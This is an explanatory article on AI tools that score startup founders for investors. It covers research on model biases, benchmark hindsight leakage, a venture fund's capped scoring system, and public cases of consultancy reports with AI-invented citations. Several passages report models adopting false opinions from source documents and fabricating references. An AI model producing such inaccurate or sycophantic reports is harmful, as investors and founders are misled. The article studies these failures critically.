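Mai and colleagues seem too strict in treating a preference for the better-described company as an illusion, because 24 statements are stronger evidence than 12 that a company is doing well. But in a follow-up, three of the four models still leaned towards the better-described company when its record was slightly worse. Whatever the reason, a first-time founder could lose out to a rival with the same record and more press coverage.

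In another task, the models read about events that might or might not be connected, such as visits by business owners that preceded price rises. They rated the connection from 1 to 7, where 4 meant uncertain. People averaged 4.3 and the models 5.4. When there was clear evidence against a connection, the ratings of the four models tested fell below 3, so they did respond to evidence, but without it they leaned toward seeing a connection. A model might similarly use a restructuring at Keller's old bank and a gap in her CV to explain why she left, without evidence that the two are related.

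Opinions in the source material affect ratings as well. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on 8,868 analysts' reports on listed companies, each of which opens by rating the share bullish, neutral or bearish. GPT-5's rating matched the analyst's in 87.4% of cases when the opening sentence was removed and in 94.6% when it was left in. When a false rating replaced the analyst's, GPT-5 adopted it in 33.5% of cases and GPT-4 in 48.8%. GPT-5 had disagreed with the analyst in only 12.6% of cases when the opening sentence was removed, so the false rating must have changed its answer in at least a fifth of cases.

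Hu and Zhao also removed every sentence that contained strongly opinionated words. Measured against later share returns, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 33.6% to 34.2% and GPT-4's from 33.9% to 35.9%. These are poor results, since 40% of the shares counted as neutral and always answering "neutral" would have been more accurate. Still, a pitch deck consists largely of an interested party's opinions, so it makes sense to give the model the facts without the opinions, and for an investor who already likes Keller to leave that out of the prompt.

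### Fixed questions instead of an overall impression

Another way to restrain a model is to replace its overall impression with questions with checkable answers. In Random Rule Forest, a method Ihlamur describes, a model writes more than 100 yes-or-no questions about founders. The method keeps the questions that best identify successes and combines their answers by vote. It scored 28.1% on VCBench, only a little above GPT-4o's 25.1%. But the most precise questions concern exits, university rank and earlier founding roles, which a reader can check against records.

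*Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI* (Katcharovski, 2026), a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, tested an older checklist called the Critical Factor Assessment. The checklist grades a venture on eight factors: features and benefits, readiness for the market, market size, barriers to entry, supply chain, the entrepreneur's experience, financial expectations, and adoption by customers. Grading by trained people can take six weeks and cost $1,400. Katcharovski had several OpenAI models grade transcripts of 600 pitches from *Shark Tank*, a television programme where founders ask wealthy investors for money. Statistical models then used the grades to predict which pitches won a deal.

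The best version correctly predicted the outcome of 51 of 60 pitches, or 85%. About 66% of pitches won a deal, so always predicting a deal would have been right about 66% of the time. Katcharovski found the best version by trying many combinations. It used only three of the eight factors, plus the total grade and the terms the founder asked for. The entrepreneur's experience was not among the three, possibly because the programme's producers had already selected for it. Versions with all eight factors were right 75% to 78% of the time.

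Katcharovski also compared the checklist with a plain request to GPT-4 on 31 pitches. The checklist version was right on 24 and plain GPT-4 on 18. The difference came from the 13 pitches that won no deal, of which the checklist version rejected 12 and plain GPT-4 only five. The checklist version also used a statistical model trained on other deals, so the questions may not account for all of the improvement. The language model still graded more generously than trained people did, by 3.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for supply chains and 2.5 points for barriers to entry.

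All these results are about whether a pitch won a deal on television. Katcharovski did not study how the companies performed afterwards. The programme's investors can back a weak business, so even a model that predicted their choices perfectly would make the same mistakes.

*DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate system on an outcome closer to business success. The system starts with four questions, about the company, its team, its product and its market, and breaks each into smaller ones. After answering these from company data and web searches, it writes arguments for and against investing. It then criticises each argument, grades it on 14 criteria and rewrites it. After two rounds, it adds up the grades of the four best arguments on each side, and the score is essentially the difference between the two totals.

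Bae and colleagues used 259 European startups that five venture funds had put on their watchlists in 2021. A quarter of them had raised a Series A or later round by September 2025. On the 130 test companies, the system's ranking had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.24, about what a random ranking would achieve. They report that the system matches the precision of human investors, but the funds had invested in only six of the 259 companies, and two of those six succeeded.

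Grades for argument quality rose with each round of criticism, but predictions on the validation data got worse after the second round. An investor who finds the case for Keller persuasive has therefore learned little about her chances of success.

### When the model already knows the outcome

Past startups are convenient for testing a founder score because their outcomes are known, but those outcomes may also be in the model's training data. If an investor tests a scoring prompt on the founders of Airbnb, a high score doesn't show that the prompt can predict success, because the training data already included accounts of the company's success.

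Hiding a founder's name does not always stop a model from identifying them. In an early trial by Chen and colleagues, o3 searched the web and identified a founder in under two minutes from descriptions of two jobs that did not name the employers. The researchers then tested recognition on 300 successful founders. When the profiles hid little more than the name, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 77% of the founders with web search, and DeepSeek-R1 identified 17% without web search. After full anonymisation, these figures fell to 15% and 1%.

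Models also made better predictions from the less anonymous profiles. GPT-4o's precision was 45.8% on them, compared with 29.1% on the anonymous ones, and o3's recall was 20.6%, compared with 7.0%. Anonymisation removes some useful information, such as which company employed the founder, but Chen and colleagues suspect that more of the difference arises because models recognise the founders. In small trials, models identified unsuccessful founders only about a third as often as successful ones, so recognising a founder is a clue that she succeeded.

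The data can also contain hindsight. Bae and colleagues tried to prevent this by using archived websites and limiting web searches to pages from before each startup's first funding round. They kept only 259 of 3,441 companies, largely because they could not reconstruct what investors had known about the rest. The model's training data may still have included information about some of the 259. For the Product Hunt data, Ihlamur and colleagues collected the follower counts of each product's makers in 2026 instead of on launch day, so makers whose companies did well had years to attract more followers. Removing these counts made little difference to the validation results.

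Trying many versions and keeping the best also inflates scores on past data. Ihlamur and colleagues ran 144 experiments and judged them on a validation set with only 53 successes. The combination they chose scored 0.126 on the ranking measure on that set, but 0.037 on a private test set. An investor who tries 20 prompts on old deals and keeps the one that picks the most winners should likewise expect it to do worse on new deals.

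Forecasting outcomes that nobody knows yet avoids most of these problems. *YC Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) does this with startups from Y Combinator, which funds about 200 at a time and presents them to investors three months later, on Demo Day. Participants predict which startups will be in the top 10% of the group just before Demo Day. The first round covered 196 startups from winter 2026 but tested no language model. The only entry counted how often Google results mentioned each startup between mid-August and the end of October 2025, shortly before the application deadline, and it found 14 of the top 20.

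That result is partly circular, because the final ranking also counts Google mentions for startups without published business figures. Counting Google mentions identified six of the 11 startups that had published figures such as revenue or users. A startup can also have a strong first three months without becoming a successful business. Ihlamur and colleagues plan a live version of their own benchmark, in which each forecast will take up to 18 months to resolve.

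### Good forecasts with false facts, and the reverse

These experiments measured how well models predict, not whether the text accompanying a prediction was true. A report can make a good prediction and still contain false statements. Suppose a report correctly states that Keller once sold a company, gives her a high score for that reason, and invents her graduation year. The score may be a sound forecast, because founders with an earlier exit succeed more often, but an investor who repeats the false year to partners has misinformed them.

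A report might cite good sources for Keller's degree, her years at the bank and her user numbers, and still give her a score of 8.7 that nobody has compared with outcomes. Some systems cap a score that rests on uncorroborated claims, but even a score based entirely on verified facts may predict nothing. Before relying on Keller's score, an investor should ask the tool's maker for past scores, with their dates, and find out what happened to the companies it scored.

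## A field study: an evidence-limited scoring system at a venture fund

Tang and Carson describe DealsFlow, a screening system that caps a startup's score when nothing outside its pitch deck supports its claims. Sapphire Capital Partners, a fund manager in Belfast, uses it to sort unsolicited applications from young companies. In October 2026, Tang and Carson compared its scores with the outcomes of companies the fund had backed. They also timed analysts who used it on 20 new applications.

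### From pitch deck to score

In DealsFlow, the model reads the deck, cites evidence and rates the company, but ordinary program code calculates the final score. Tang and Carson did not trust the model to calculate it because model outputs tend to agree with the input documents, and pitch decks are optimistic. Models also give different answers on different runs, and the reasons a model gives for a score may have little to do with how it produced it.

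The software finishes all its searches before the model rates anything. If the model chose its own searches, it might look up Maria Keller's old bank on one run and skip it on the next. Fixed queries reduce this variation but don't remove it, because the search tool rotates between search engines, web pages change, and the software keeps results for only 24 hours. Tang and Carson scored each company once with each version of the system, so they don't know how much a score would change on a second run.

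The model uses the deck and the numbered sources to rate six categories from 0 to 100: vision, market, financials, founders, traction (signs of real demand, such as revenue or signed customers) and differentiation from competitors. In every category, 75 or more means exceptional or clearly strong, and 55 to 74 means credible with open questions. The model is instructed to judge a company against what is normal for its stage and not to deduct points for missing corroboration, because the code does that afterwards.

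The code can cap ratings in four categories that Tang and Carson treat as factual: market, financials, traction and differentiation. If the model labels a category as backed by neither a web source nor the company register, its rating can be at most 78 for an early-stage company, 60 for a growth-stage one, and 70 if the deck does not make the stage clear. Early-stage companies get the higher cap because few of them have left much public evidence, and a single strict cap would mostly reward publicity. The code finds the stage by looking for words such as "seed" or "Series A" in what the deck reports, so founders have some influence over which cap they face.

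The final score is a weighted average:

score = (1.0 × vision + 2.0 × founders + 1.5 × (market + financials + traction + differentiation)) / 9

Suppose the model gives a company 90 in every category and finds no corroboration for any of them.

| Category | Weight | Model's rating | After the cap, early stage | After the cap, growth stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 1.0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Founders | 2.0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
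| Market | 1.5 | 90 | 78 | 60 |
| Financials | 1.5 | 90 | 78 | 60 |
| Traction | 1.5 | 90 | 78 | 60 |
| Differentiation | 1.5 | 90 | 78 | 60 |
| **Score** | | **90** | **82** | **70** |

*The writer's own example, using the published weights and caps.*

The early-stage cap of 78 is lenient because 78 is still in the top band. A young company can therefore count as clearly strong in all four factual categories with its own pitch deck as the only evidence. If the model also gives it 100 for vision and founders, its overall score is 85.3.

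The cap also depends on a label that the model applies, and the published definitions don't require a web source to be independent of the founder. A news story copied from Keller's press release could therefore lift the cap on her traction rating.

After the cap, the same model goes over the ratings again as a sceptic. It receives each category's rating with the evidence cited for it and proposes a revision. The code ignores any increase and limits each reduction to 20 points. If s is the rating after the cap and r is the sceptic's proposal, the new rating is

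max(s − 20, min(s, r))

In the early-stage example, the traction rating is 78. If the sceptic proposes 85, the rating stays at 78. If it proposes 50, the rating falls to 58, and the company's overall score drops from 82 to 78.7. The instructions allow the sceptic to lower a rating only when it can name a specific contradiction or implausibility. Missing corroboration doesn't count, because the cap is supposed to account for it already.

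### Why the founder rating escapes the cap

The founder category has the highest weight of the six, in line with surveys in which venture capitalists rank the team first. But Tang and Carson don't apply the cap to it because they consider it, like vision, judgement-based and "rarely externally checkable".

This is partly true. No register records whether Keller understands payments well enough to build her product. But the model bases that judgement on her degree, her job title and her five years at a bank, and someone other than Keller could confirm or deny each of these. Tang and Carson's list of what counts as corroboration for this category includes web sources about the founder and Companies House records of company officers. The model labels the support for the founder category, as it does for the others, but the code doesn't act on that label.

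As a result, an invented job that contradicts nothing else in the file gets past both safeguards. The cap does not cover it, and the sceptic is instructed not to deduct points for missing corroboration. If the job raises Keller's founder rating from 70 to 90, her overall score rises by 4.4 points. By comparison, the cap lowered scores in the fund's portfolio by an average of 1.2 points.

A better argument for the exemption is that these facts are hard to check in a quick first screening. Companies House lists directors, not employees, and a first-time founder may have neither a directorship nor any press coverage. Under a strict cap, she would lose points for being unknown. However, traction is also hard to check for a company that has barely launched, and Tang and Carson gave that category a lenient cap rather than exempting it. They could have done the same for the founder category, or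 split it in two and capped only the part about past experience.

In the worked example, a cap on the founder score would lower the early-stage company's overall score from 82 to 79.3 and the growth-stage company's from 70 to 63.3. Nobody has tested whether this would improve the scores' predictions of outcomes. The existing cap improved prediction little, so the main reason to extend it is honesty, because a high founder score ought to mean that somebody confirmed the founder's history.

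### Scores against outcomes

The fund supplied records of 243 investments made between September 2015 and April 2026. The recent ones are of little use for testing a score because the fund had written off none of the 73 companies it had backed in the last two years. A score that favoured recent investments would therefore appear to predict failures well. To avoid this, Tang and Carson used the 142 companies that the fund had backed at least three years earlier. The fund had written off 43 of these, while 22 had produced more than twice the money invested, counting cash received and current valuations.

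Tang and Carson calculated the rank correlation between each company's score and its value relative to the money invested. The correlation is 1 if the companies are in the same order by score and by value, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They also calculated the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen company the fund did not write off has a higher score than a randomly chosen company it did. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They calculated a second AUC for telling the companies worth more than twice the investment from the rest.

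| Basis of the ranking | Rank correlation with value | AUC, write-offs | AUC, more than doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | 0.381 | 0.681 | 0.727 |
| Model with cap | 0.384 | 0.681 | 0.751 |
| Model with sceptic | 0.435 | 0.705 | 0.762 |
| Model with both | 0.451 | 0.709 | 0.791 |
| Number of corroborated categories | 0.216 | 0.605 | 0.696 |
| Sector, stage and first cheque | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

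*Results on 142 investments at least three years old.*

When comparing a write-off with another company, the system with both safeguards ranked the write-off lower in about 71% of pairs, compared with 68% for the model without them. The improvement is small but probably real, since its 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 5.0 percentage points.

The "model without safeguards" also had much more support than an ordinary chatbot. It had the same search results and rated the same six categories as the version with safeguards, and code averaged its ratings. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the whole design improves on simply asking a chatbot for a founder score.

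A simple statistical model using only a company's sector, its stage and the size of the fund's first cheque had a rank correlation of 0.27. The language model's figures are higher, but the margins of error overlap, and Tang and Carson do not claim a difference. The size of the first cheque, a rough guide to the fund's enthusiasm at the time, was almost useless by itself for identifying write-offs, with an AUC of 0.51.

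Most of the gain came from the sceptic. It changed the scores of 135 of the 142 companies and took off three points on average, while the cap changed 69 scores. The sceptic may have helped by finding real contradictions, or because combining two noisy judgements usually gives a steadier result than relying on one, whatever the second reviewer is told to look for. Tang and Carson did not compare the sceptic with a second reviewer that could also raise scores, or with a plain average of two ratings. An investor using a chat product can still ask for a second review that has to name specific contradictions, which takes little extra effort.

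Adding the cap to the sceptic detectably improved only its identification of companies that had more than doubled, raising the AUC from 0.762 to 0.791. Those companies also had the most outside evidence by the time of the test, so this result is the easiest to explain by hindsight.

Even taken at face value, the scores are coarse. Three-quarters of the companies that more than doubled in value scored at least 73, and three-quarters of the write-offs scored about 70 or less. The scores barely distinguish companies that lost only part of their value from write-offs, with medians of 65.0 and 65.2. The difference between a 66 and a 69 is too small a basis for choosing which founder to meet.

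### Hindsight in the search results

The decks dated from before each investment, but the other evidence was current. The web searches had no date limit. The register data gave each company's present status, so a failed company could appear as dissolved. The model, GPT-6 Luna, had training data up to May 2026, so it may also have memorized some outcomes, as models did in the prediction experiments.

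Among the companies that more than doubled, the model labelled 64% of the factual categories as corroborated, compared with 38% among the write-offs. Hindsight would produce this pattern, because a successful company collects press coverage for years while a failed one often disappears from the web. But a company with real customers at the start would also have had more evidence on the day of the decision. Tang and Carson say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

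They did check how far corroboration could explain the scores by ranking companies on the number of corroborated categories alone. The rank correlation was 0.22, compared with 0.45 for the full system. On the two AUC measures, however, the full system's lead over the simple count could be due to chance. The comparison also can't rule out hindsight in the ratings themselves, because the model read the same undated pages when it set them. An article from 2025 about a company's largest customer could raise its traction rating directly, whatever label the model gave.

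Limiting the searches by date would probably still have let in some later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions with known answers, searching for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

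Later information got in in several ways. Site owners had updated old pages, and some pages displayed the wrong date. A list of related stories beside one 2016 article mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. Omissions could also be informative. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran, running to 2025, listed no war. A startup's absence from the web after 2022 gives a similar hint about what happened to it.

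El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on 93 yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Their model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with pages that strongly hinted at the answer or revealed it, so nearly all the benefit of searching came from hindsight. The usual effect would be smaller, because they chose questions for which some page revealed the answer.

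The problem was worse for older questions. About 46% of the pages contained later information when the cut-off was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% when it was in 2025. The DealsFlow test covers investments made in 2023 or earlier and used no date filter. Even a perfect filter would not remove all the effects of hindsight. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a search engine ranks old pages with its present algorithm, which can favour what later turned out to matter.

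Tang and Carson recommend scoring new applications as they arrive and waiting for the results. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a test of this kind. Language models ranked about 79% of pairs of ventures correctly, compared with 60% for the best human, but they worked from standardised descriptions, not research on founders.

### Whom the fund scored, and who did the scoring

All 142 companies had already passed the fund's own selection. They are harder to rank because the obviously weak applicants are missing, and the study has no evidence about companies the fund turned away. DealsFlow can automatically reject applications that score below a threshold, although only people can approve an investment. A good founder with a low score might therefore never reach a human reader, and the study cannot show how often that would happen. Tang and Carson recommend that users review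 a sample of the automatic rejections, and add that, in practice, companies with little public evidence go to an analyst.

The fund first invested in every company in the test at seed stage, so the test provides little evidence about the stricter cap for growth-stage companies. Many outcomes are also provisional. The fund still valued 26 of the 142 companies at what it had paid, and it often sets the valuations of companies it still holds.

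The study is not independent of the fund either. Sapphire and Queen's University Belfast jointly own the DealsFlow code, and two of the four authors work at Sapphire, Boyd Carson and Vasiliki Carson, who is its co-founder and chief executive. In *Advancing AI in investment management*, Vasiliki Carson (2026) introduced Tang as the person who would lead the development of the fund's digital platform under a two-year partnership with the university. The portfolio data, code and prompts are private, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. To the team's credit, they disclose these ties and report how little their main safeguard, the cap, achieved.

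### Twenty new applications

For the trial, two analysts who work with the fund processed 20 applications that had no known outcome. One analyst assessed each application by hand and the other used DealsFlow, with each analyst doing ten applications by each method. Assessing an application by hand took 44.7 minutes on average, from opening the deck to finishing a summary. Using DealsFlow took 18.9 minutes of the analyst's time, after the software had run unattended for about six minutes.

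Analysts spent about half of the 18.9 minutes checking sources (7.0 minutes) and fixing errors (2.4 minutes). The reports contained an average of 12 cited claims, so an analyst who checked every one had about 35 seconds for each. That is long enough to see whether a page mentions a payments job at a bank, but perhaps not to confirm that the page is about the same Maria Keller.

The same two analysts then rated all 240 cited claims against their sources. They judged 84.2% fully supported, 9.2% partly supported and 4.2% unsupported, and they could not open the source for the remaining 2.5%. This compares well with most of the citation audits, although the ratings exclude uncited statements.

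Fourteen of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. The analysts made 29 corrections in all:

| Correction | Number |
|---|---|
| Toning down an overstated or partly supported claim | 12 |
| Removing or replacing an unsupported claim | 8 |
| Adding a material issue that the report had left out | 6 |
| Repairing a citation | 3 |

They had found nine material omissions but made only six additions, and two unsupported statements remained in the finished assessments. Tang and Carson did not grade the errors by severity, so some of the 29 may be trivial.

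The corroboration labels were wrong in both directions. The analysts could not confirm, from the cited sources, six of the 48 categories that the model had labelled as backed by a web source or the register. They could corroborate seven of the 32 that it had labelled as resting on the deck or on nothing. The first mistake exempts a high rating from the cap, and the second caps a high rating that had evidence behind it. Either mistake in a single category rated 90 shifts the overall score by two points at an early stage and by five at a growth stage. The analysts did not check the labels for founders, the most heavily weighted category, because the cap doesn't use them, so the trial provides no error rate for those labels.

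Before discussing their ratings, the analysts agreed on 223 of the 240 claims, or 93%. Most of these were easy cases in which both found full support. They agreed on only 28 of the 45 claims that at least one of them had doubts about. They were also not neutral judges, because they could see the system's labels and scores and had each used DealsFlow on half of the applications. One of the authors settled the disagreements that remained after discussion.

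Analysts clearly finish sooner with DealsFlow, but we don't know whether their assessments are as good. Tang and Carson did not compare the quality of the two sets of assessments or check whether the analysts reached different conclusions.

### A similar tool for charitable projects

Manival does a similar job for people who fund charitable projects. Nottingham (2025), in *Announcing Manival*, says a small team built it in a couple of weeks. The user chooses the criteria, such as the expertise of a project's leaders. One model searches the web and gives a score with reasons for each criterion, and another, Claude Opus, turns these into an overall evaluation. DealsFlow combines its ratings with a fixed formula, so an investor can work out exactly how they led to a score of 82, whereas a Manival user has to rely on the model's own account of how it weighed the scores.

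Nottingham gave no accuracy figures and expected the tool to be useful mainly for flagging projects that deserve a closer look. One reader of the announcement tried it on an applicant they knew and was surprised by the low score. Manival had deducted points because it had no information about the team's background, although plenty was available. We can't tell from one case how common such errors are, but DealsFlow made a similar mistake when it wrongly labelled the seven categories as uncorroborated. Before rejecting a founder for a low score, an investor should check whether the tool found something bad or only lacked information.

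Tests of other systems that score grant applications have had mixed results. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system that ranks proposals through more than a thousand head-to-head comparisons. On over 200 past applications, it was about as good as generalist reviewers at identifying the ones the organisation had funded. This measures agreement with the funder's past choices, not whether the projects succeeded. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) found fairly low correlations between models' scores and the average scores of human reviewers. The reviewers did not agree closely with each other either, but the best model agreed with them even less.

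## Recorded cases: false reports, false founders and who answers for them

Analysts in the DealsFlow trial corrected 14 of 20 reports before anyone relied on them. When professionals skip that step, the errors sometimes become public, but no known case involves a founder report. No published case shows an investor backing or refusing a founder because a language model invented a degree, job or other credential.

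The absence of public cases involving founder reports is poor evidence that none have happened. Investors rarely publish their reports or explain a refusal in detail, and a founder who never sees the report can't point out a mistake in it. An investor who later learns that Maria Keller has no master's degree will probably suspect Keller before suspecting the software. The public cases come from neighbouring areas, so they apply to founder reports only by analogy.

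### Invented sources in consultants' reports

In July 2025, the Australian government published a 237-page report by Deloitte on the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, describes how Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited a law professor at his university with a book outside her field. The book did not exist, and the report also cited nonexistent academic papers and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

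Rudge caught the first error because he knew the professor's work. A founder report seldom has a reader who knows the founder's work, unless the investor shows it to one of Keller's former colleagues.

A revised version in October left out the false references and disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system. Deloitte wrote that the changes did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. That may be true, since the review mainly tested a computer system against policy and business rules. Even then, readers who took the false references as support for the findings were misled. The corrections were also incomplete. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page shows that another corrected version replaced the October one in February 2026.

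Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, or 22%, of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". A month after the refund, Fortune (2025) reported fabricated research in a second Deloitte report, written for a government in Canada. Paoli adds that the UK's accounting regulator warned the four largest accounting firms in June 2025 that they were failing to monitor how AI affected the quality of their audits.

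EY, another of the four, had a similar problem with a 44-page study of loyalty-programme fraud that its Canadian firm published in late 2025. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the study's sources. Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026) reports that GPTZero judged 16 of the 27 references to be hallucinated, and that EY removed the study from its website. Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'* says the 16 include misattributed sources as well as fabricated ones.

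GPTZero, which sells software that detects false citations, found this study by scanning consulting firms' reports for them, so the case doesn't show how common they are. It also judged some citations false because the link was dead and it could not find the article. A few of those pages may once have existed, as Rao and colleagues found for many dead links in model-written answers. But dead links don't explain why the study contradicts itself. Its summary valued all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and stated that customers leave 30% to 50% of them unused. Six pages later, the study gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, which at those rates would make the total at least $400 billion. One version cited Forbes and the other McKinsey, and GPTZero could find neither of the cited publications.

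GPTZero traced the McKinsey reference to a blog post on a small financial technology site, which had listed the same nonexistent report six months earlier. EY's study repeated the reference word for word, and an Australian newspaper article that mentioned the study then ran in more than 60 papers. When GPTZero asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity how long it takes to detect loyalty fraud, all three drew on EY's study. An invented detail about Keller could spread in the same way. If a startup news site publishes a model-written profile of her that contains the detail, a research agent can cite the profile as an outside source with a working link, so source grounding may not catch the error.

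### What Kroll finds in the reports it checks

Kroll, an investigations firm, sells a service that checks AI-written research for clients who are about to invest, sue or choose a partner. This research resembles founder reports more closely than a government review does. Kroll's *AI Report Validation* lists faults that its investigators have seen repeatedly. It gives no examples and omits both the number of reports examined and the share that had each fault. Kroll benefits if readers distrust AI-written research, and its clients presumably send in the reports they already doubt. The list is therefore most useful where independent tests have found the same faults.

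Other research supports several of the faults Kroll reports. Kroll says models invent relationships between people because their names match, and Han and colleagues measured a similar error with company records. Kroll also found that models include facts from the wrong period, a fault that a practitioner in Luo and colleagues' paper found in investment memos. Models also write narratives that confirm what the client seems to want, according to Kroll, which is consistent with Hu and Zhao's finding that GPT-5 often adopted a false rating when the source document opened with one. Kroll also describes models that repeat the same few facts across sections, which makes the report seem to rest on more evidence than it does.

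Other items concern how a report weighs what it finds, which few of the audits measured. Kroll has seen models turn minor issues into major warnings through repetition and framing, and present ordinary business practices as suspicious. A model might treat Keller's decision to register her company in Delaware as a sign of secrecy, although American startups do this routinely. Kroll has also seen models play down serious, well-documented allegations because they could not find a second source. An investor can cause this error by telling a model to ignore anything that only one source supports. This rule works well against rumours, but it would also discard a court judgment that appears in only one source.

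Kroll's claim that AI has no access to professional sources such as company registries and litigation records is too sweeping. AI often lacks access to paid databases, but DealsFlow retrieves entries from Companies House, and an investor can upload a court file.

### A user number that was false at its source

Charlie Javice founded Frank in about 2017 to help American students apply for federal financial aid. In 2021, she offered the company to two large banks and told both that it had 4.25 million users. According to FDIC OIG's *Startup CEO Charlie Javice Sentenced To 85 Months In Prison*, a US government page that reproduces the prosecutors' announcement, Javice defined a user as someone who had signed up for an account and whose first name, last name, email address and phone number Frank held. By that definition, Frank had about 300,000 users, so her figure was about 14 times the real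 one.

One of the banks, JPMorgan Chase, tried to verify the figure. Javice asked Frank's director of engineering to generate artificial customer data, and when the director refused, she hired an outside data scientist to do it. She then gave the artificial data to a vendor that both sides had agreed on. The vendor correctly told the bank that the file contained more than 4.25 million rows, but nobody had established that the rows described real people with accounts at Frank.

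JPMorgan bought Frank for $175 million. Javice and Olivier Amar, its chief growth officer, had bought real data about 4.5 million students on the open market for $105,000. When the bank later asked for Frank's user data for a marketing campaign, Javice gave it the purchased data.

In March 2025, a jury convicted both Javice and Amar of conspiracy, wire fraud, bank fraud and securities fraud. The judge sentenced Javice to 85 months in prison and ordered her to forfeit $22.4 million and pay $287.5 million in restitution. She and Amar are jointly responsible for the restitution.

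Stempel (2026), in *US judge will not toss Charlie Javice conviction for defrauding JPMorgan*, reports that the judge refused in March 2026 to throw out the verdict over his law clerks' ties to the bank's outside lawyers. Javice has appealed. Lee (2026), in *Jury Found Charlie Javice Guilty Judge Gave Her to 85 Months*, quotes a court order that leaves her on bail during the appeal, and describes her request on 2 June for phone-based tracking instead of a GPS monitor. The Miami Herald, citing the Justice Department, reports that she is already serving her sentence. Both reports can be true only if she entered prison after that request. Quartz (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that she is seeking a presidential pardon. JPMorgan is trying to recover $45 million in connection with its purchase of Frank, but three of Frank's former investors argue that the bank gave up those claims,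 according to Law360's *JPMorgan Can't Reclaim $45M For Frank Fraud, Investors Say*.

No language model appears in the government's account, but a model summarising Frank's sales material would have repeated the figure of 4.25 million users and cited the deck, because it would have had no independent count. Even a model with the customer file could have counted the rows and reached the same answer as the vendor.

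If an investor had told a capable model to look for implausible claims, it might have compared 4.25 million with the number of students who apply for aid each year. The comparison could have prompted a good question, but only records that Javice did not control could have refuted the claim.

### Investors who rely on one another's checks

JPMorgan asked for evidence, but Aran and Packin argue that venture investors under time pressure often leave the checking to one another, and that their incentives encourage this. About 6% of venture investments typically produce 60% or more of the returns, so a fund can survive many bad companies but may suffer for years if it misses an exceptional one. Founders of sought-after companies can choose their investors, and funds compete by being quick and easy to work with. An investor seems more helpful asking about the founder's vision than asking for bank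 statements, which seems slow and suspicious.

Each fund therefore has a reason to let somebody else ask for the bank statements. It sees a respected firm among the existing investors and assumes that firm has checked. Aran and Packin call this "proxy due diligence", a term they trace to a warning by the investor Bill Gurley. The respected firm may have made the same assumption about someone else. All the investors would benefit if one of them checked thoroughly, but that investor would bear the cost and might lose the deal.

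Aran and Packin's main example is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that raised more than $2 billion before it collapsed in 2022. Sequoia Capital invested $214 million after what it called a rigorous process, but did not uncover the problematic ties between FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm with the same founder. Tiger Global hired the consulting firm Bain before it invested $38 million. Aran and Packin think the rush of 2021 probably led Sequoia's team to rely on reputation and on other investors. They infer this from accounts written after the collapse, and one famous failure can't show how often funds behave this way. Still, FTX and Frank show that human diligence is an imperfect standard for judging a model's report. If a model and an investment committee agree about a founder, both may have relied on the same unchecked claim.

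Software can also be used to judge founders by their earlier investors. One quantitative fund interviewed by Hellmann and colleagues has stopped measuring founders directly because it considers the data too noisy. It now estimates founder quality from the past performance of a company's earlier investors. That may be a reasonable way to forecast returns, but it cannot show whether a founder told those investors the truth.

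### Models on both sides of the pitch

The firms that Hellmann and colleagues interviewed also use models to decide which founders a person will meet. At one firm, software narrows about a thousand startups a week to a few dozen, and another estimates that only the top 5% to 7% of teams get a partner's direct attention. Interviewees recommended that people audit these filters, particularly for very young companies, because there is little data on them and the software may exclude unusual founders.

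Funds trust models less as the decision gets closer. Several tried giving a model an indicative vote on the investment committee, but worried that it was too agreeable or too fragile to offer an independent opinion. Some firms have found it more useful as a critic that searches a memo for weak arguments and missing evidence before the committee meets. The 30 interviews included two exceptions. One fund's committee consists of two partners and a model, and considers a deal only if the model favours it. Another fund has no committee and invests when several models agree, although it never leads a deal and accepts only predefined terms.

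Founders also use language models, and investors have begun to complain. *AI Pitch Decks* (Stanislavova, 2026) describes investors facing a "sea of sameness". *VCs backed the AI boom. Now founders are burying them in slop* (Robbins, 2026) reports that investors now screen founders by how they use AI in emails and pitch decks. Willison (2026) quotes Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, who says he has never knowingly finished reading an email that AI wrote and a person signed, and compares reading one to "being lied to".

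These are investors' opinions, and none of the investors measured whether founders who write this way do worse. Guessing from style that a model wrote a text can also be unfair to a founder who wrote it herself. Content is a bigger concern than style for the accuracy of founder reports. If Keller asks a model to polish her deck and it adds a false market share that she doesn't notice, the investor's model will repeat the figure and cite the deck, although neither side meant to deceive the other.

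### False accusations

The Frank case shows that believing false praise can be expensive. False accusations harm innocent people, who may never learn why they lost the business.

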